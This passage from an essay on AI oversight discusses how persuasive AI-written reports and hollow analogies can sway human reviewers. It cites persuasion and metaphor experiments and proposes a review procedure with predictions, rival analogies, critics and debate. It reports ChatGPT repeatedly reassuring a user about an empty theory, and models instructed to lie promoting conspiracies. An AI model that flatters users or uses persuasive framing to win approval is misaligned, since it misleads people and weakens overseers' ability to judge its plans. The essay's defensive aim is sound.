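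Some evidence suggests that reviewers neglect to check. Liao and Sundar found that a verification tool made people more sceptical. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), appears to describe the same experiment. According to the report, only about half of the 477 participants used the fact-check.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. But the scoring method also changed between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

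### Persuasion without accuracy

An overseer reading an AI's case for its own plan is in much the same position as the participants in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Almost 7,000 people had text conversations, mostly about British policy. In the first two experiments, AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

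The AI systems' main advantage was apparently the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent.

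Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so an overseer should not treat that feeling as evidence for a plan.

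Nobody counted the analogies in these conversations. The closest result is that human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. This suggests that the number of claims in an AI's report may be a bigger problem for reviewers than its comparisons.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is little help to an overseer, who usually has to approve or reject a plan soon after reading it.

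### Do metaphors change decisions?

Studies of metaphor come closer to isolating the effect of a comparison. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Some versions called crime a beast and others a virus, but the statistics were the same. The researchers had first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread.

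The table shows the share of participants who favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, over social reform. In the fourth and fifth experiments, participants chose which of these subjects to investigate. The last row is from a later study by other researchers.

| Experiment | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1: metaphor repeated through the report | 74% | 56% |
| 2: a single word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
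| 3: no metaphor, but a synonym task with "beast" or "virus" beforehand | 64% | 65% |
| 4: a single word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5: a single word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues' largest experiment | 53% | 55% |

The third experiment suggests that the words had to describe crime to have an effect. The fifth suggests that the metaphor influenced how people interpreted the facts that followed it. Few people knew it had affected them. In the first experiment, only 3 per cent named it as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics, so asking reviewers whether an analogy swayed them is unlikely to reveal much.

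Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect in four experiments. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked for opinions before people read the report. Reading any version of the report made people favour enforcement more. The first three experiments had only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people. In that experiment, 56 per cent of those who read the neutral version ranked an enforcement measure first, about the same as with either metaphor.

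Other attempts to reproduce the effect succeeded. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found it again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, even among participants who had forgotten the metaphor. Participants in that study chose from a list of policies, so the list alone can't explain why Steen and colleagues found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reproduced the effect once more in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, although public opinion about crime had changed. Two independent researchers, Christmann and Göhring, reproduced it in German with both similes and metaphors in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*.

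Metaphor probably has a small average effect on persuasion. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined earlier experiments comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found an average correlation of about 0.07 with attitude change, roughly the difference between persuading 46.5 and 53.5 per cent of an audience. They estimated a much larger correlation, about 0.42, for a single new metaphor about a familiar subject near the start of a message. The larger figure may not apply to an overseer, who is reviewing work on an unfamiliar subject.

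These experiments compared one metaphor with another or with plain wording, not hollow analogies with explanatory ones. The beast and virus metaphors have different effects because each supports a definite policy. A hollow analogy gives readers less to infer, so it may do more to make them confident in a conclusion than to change their conclusion.

### People convinced by AI-written theories

In August 2025, *The New York Times* described a corporate recruiter near Toronto who asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics in which numbers change over time. He asked dozens of times whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero.

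The case shows that a person can become convinced of an empty theory, but it doesn't show that loose comparisons convinced them. Flattery and the length of the conversation may have mattered more. The case does illustrate the value of a second opinion from a source that hasn't taken part in the discussion, since asking the same chatbot again was no substitute.

There is better evidence about conspiracy theories, which, like hollow analogies, are hard to refute, because a believer can usually explain contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told AI models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially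 as well as lower it. Participants also rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards work less well against hollow analogies because an instruction to be accurate forbids false statements, and a hollow analogy may not contain any.

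### A review procedure

An overseer can ask what is left of an argument without its analogy, instead of judging how good the analogy sounds. The steps below use the filter example.

1. Restate the argument without the analogy. The manager writes down what the report claims about the filter and why, using no words borrowed from medicine. If this proves impossible, the manager asks the AI system to do it. Any reason that the system adds at this stage is a new argument and needs its own evidence.

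2. Demand predictions that could fail, with a probability for each. "The filter will be robust" is too vague. "It will block at least 90 per cent of full-strength versions of last year's attacks" is definite enough. The vaccine comparison also suggests that the filter will do badly against new kinds of attack, and the list should include unwelcome predictions of this sort.

3. Ask for a rival analogy with the opposite conclusion. A weak filter might be like a half-finished course of antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. On this view, attackers would learn what gets through and the attacks would become harder to stop. The manager then asks which fact would decide between the two comparisons. Here it is whether attackers can see which attempts fail and try again.

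4. Let someone who has not read the report score the predictions. An engineer receives the list and a plain description of the filter, and writes down how likely each prediction seems. After the tests, the engineer marks each one right or wrong.

5. Withhold approval if nothing remains. If the restated argument has a gap where the analogy was and the system can offer no prediction that would fill it, the manager has no grounds for approving the filter. The filter may still be good, so the manager should send the report back with a request for a test instead of rejecting the idea.

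The engineer's estimates show how much the report's argument contributed. Suppose the AI system gave the prediction about last year's attacks a probability of 95 per cent, and the engineer gave it 50 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, the system scores 0.93 bits higher than the engineer if the prediction comes true and 3.32 bits lower if it fails. If the engineer had also said 95 per cent, a successful test would still be a reason to approve the filter, but the vaccine comparison would have added nothing to what a plain description suggested.

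Having the engineer score predictions is better than having them rate the analogy, because raters agree only weakly about whether mappings are sound. The engineer should also see the test results before reading the prose, because in the crime experiments a metaphor affected people's choices when it came before the facts but not after them.

Some evidence suggests that asking for a rival analogy is practical. In one of the experiments in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people who deliberately compared the beast and virus metaphors could work out which policies each one supported. The experiment didn't test whether the comparison protected them from being influenced. The purpose of a rival is to identify a fact that someone can check. It doesn't refute the original, since a clever writer can find an analogy for almost any conclusion.

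The procedure as a whole is untested, and it takes time. Experience with fact-checking tools suggests that many reviewers will skip it if it is optional, so an organisation should make the scored predictions a condition of approval for important decisions. For a minor decision that is easy to reverse, the restatement may be enough. Limiting the report's length should also help by reducing the number of claims a reviewer has to absorb, though it won't make those claims more accurate.

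Some predictions can't be tested before the decision. For example, a safety argument may concern an accident that would happen once in ten years. The overseer can then ask for predictions about earlier signs, such as how often a backup system should activate during the first month, or approve a limited trial in which a failure would do little harm. If neither is possible and the argument still depends on the analogy, someone who knows the subject has to examine the missing step.

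### Help from critics and debates

An overseer can also ask another AI system to find faults. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. The overseer could ask a critic of the filter report only to name a result that the vaccine comparison would not rule out.

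In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues ran a similar test with people as debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

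Debate doesn't always help. In two earlier studies, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for and against an answer did not make people more accurate. Debaters in the successful trials also had the advantage of being able to quote the story, but quoting a passage can't settle whether a filter is like a vaccine. People debating an analogy should argue about specific predictions and the records or tests that bear on them.

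Two of the persuasion studies suggest how to run such a debate. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of a model promoting a conspiracy theory, so criticism can still help after the overseer has read a persuasive report. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings are a reason to give both sides the same word limit, so that neither can win by making more claims. The overseer should still check the decisive claims, because two systems that share a mistake may never expose it by debating.

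### The cost of banning analogies

A company could avoid some of this work by forbidding analogies in reports that need approval, but the rule would be hard to apply because so much ordinary language is metaphorical. According to *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, metaphors may make up 10 to 20 per cent of natural discourse. When Steen and colleagues removed the supporting metaphors from the crime report, they had to replace "ravaging" with "with disastrous effects on" and rewrite the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened". A sentence saying that a filter "blocks" an "attack" would need similar rewriting.

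A ban would also remove useful analogies. Well-explained analogies have sometimes improved readers' test scores, and models that used analogies to search for research ideas produced far more novel ones. An overseer who doesn't know the subject may need a comparison to understand what a plan involves, and technical language without one is no easier to check.

If the AI system got its idea from a comparison, leaving that out would hide a possible source of error. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention a crime-prevention programme in Chicago, run by an epidemiologist, that treats crime as a contagious disease. Anyone reviewing that programme would want to know about the comparison, because it suggests what to check, such as whether violence spreads from person to person.

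A better rule is to put the evidence first and the analogy in a separate section that also states its mapping and known limits. The decision should cite only the evidence. Developers could also have graders score an answer's predictions separately from its prose, so that a vivid comparison can't raise the score for content. Marking down every analogy in training might teach models to avoid the word "like" without fixing the gaps in their arguments.
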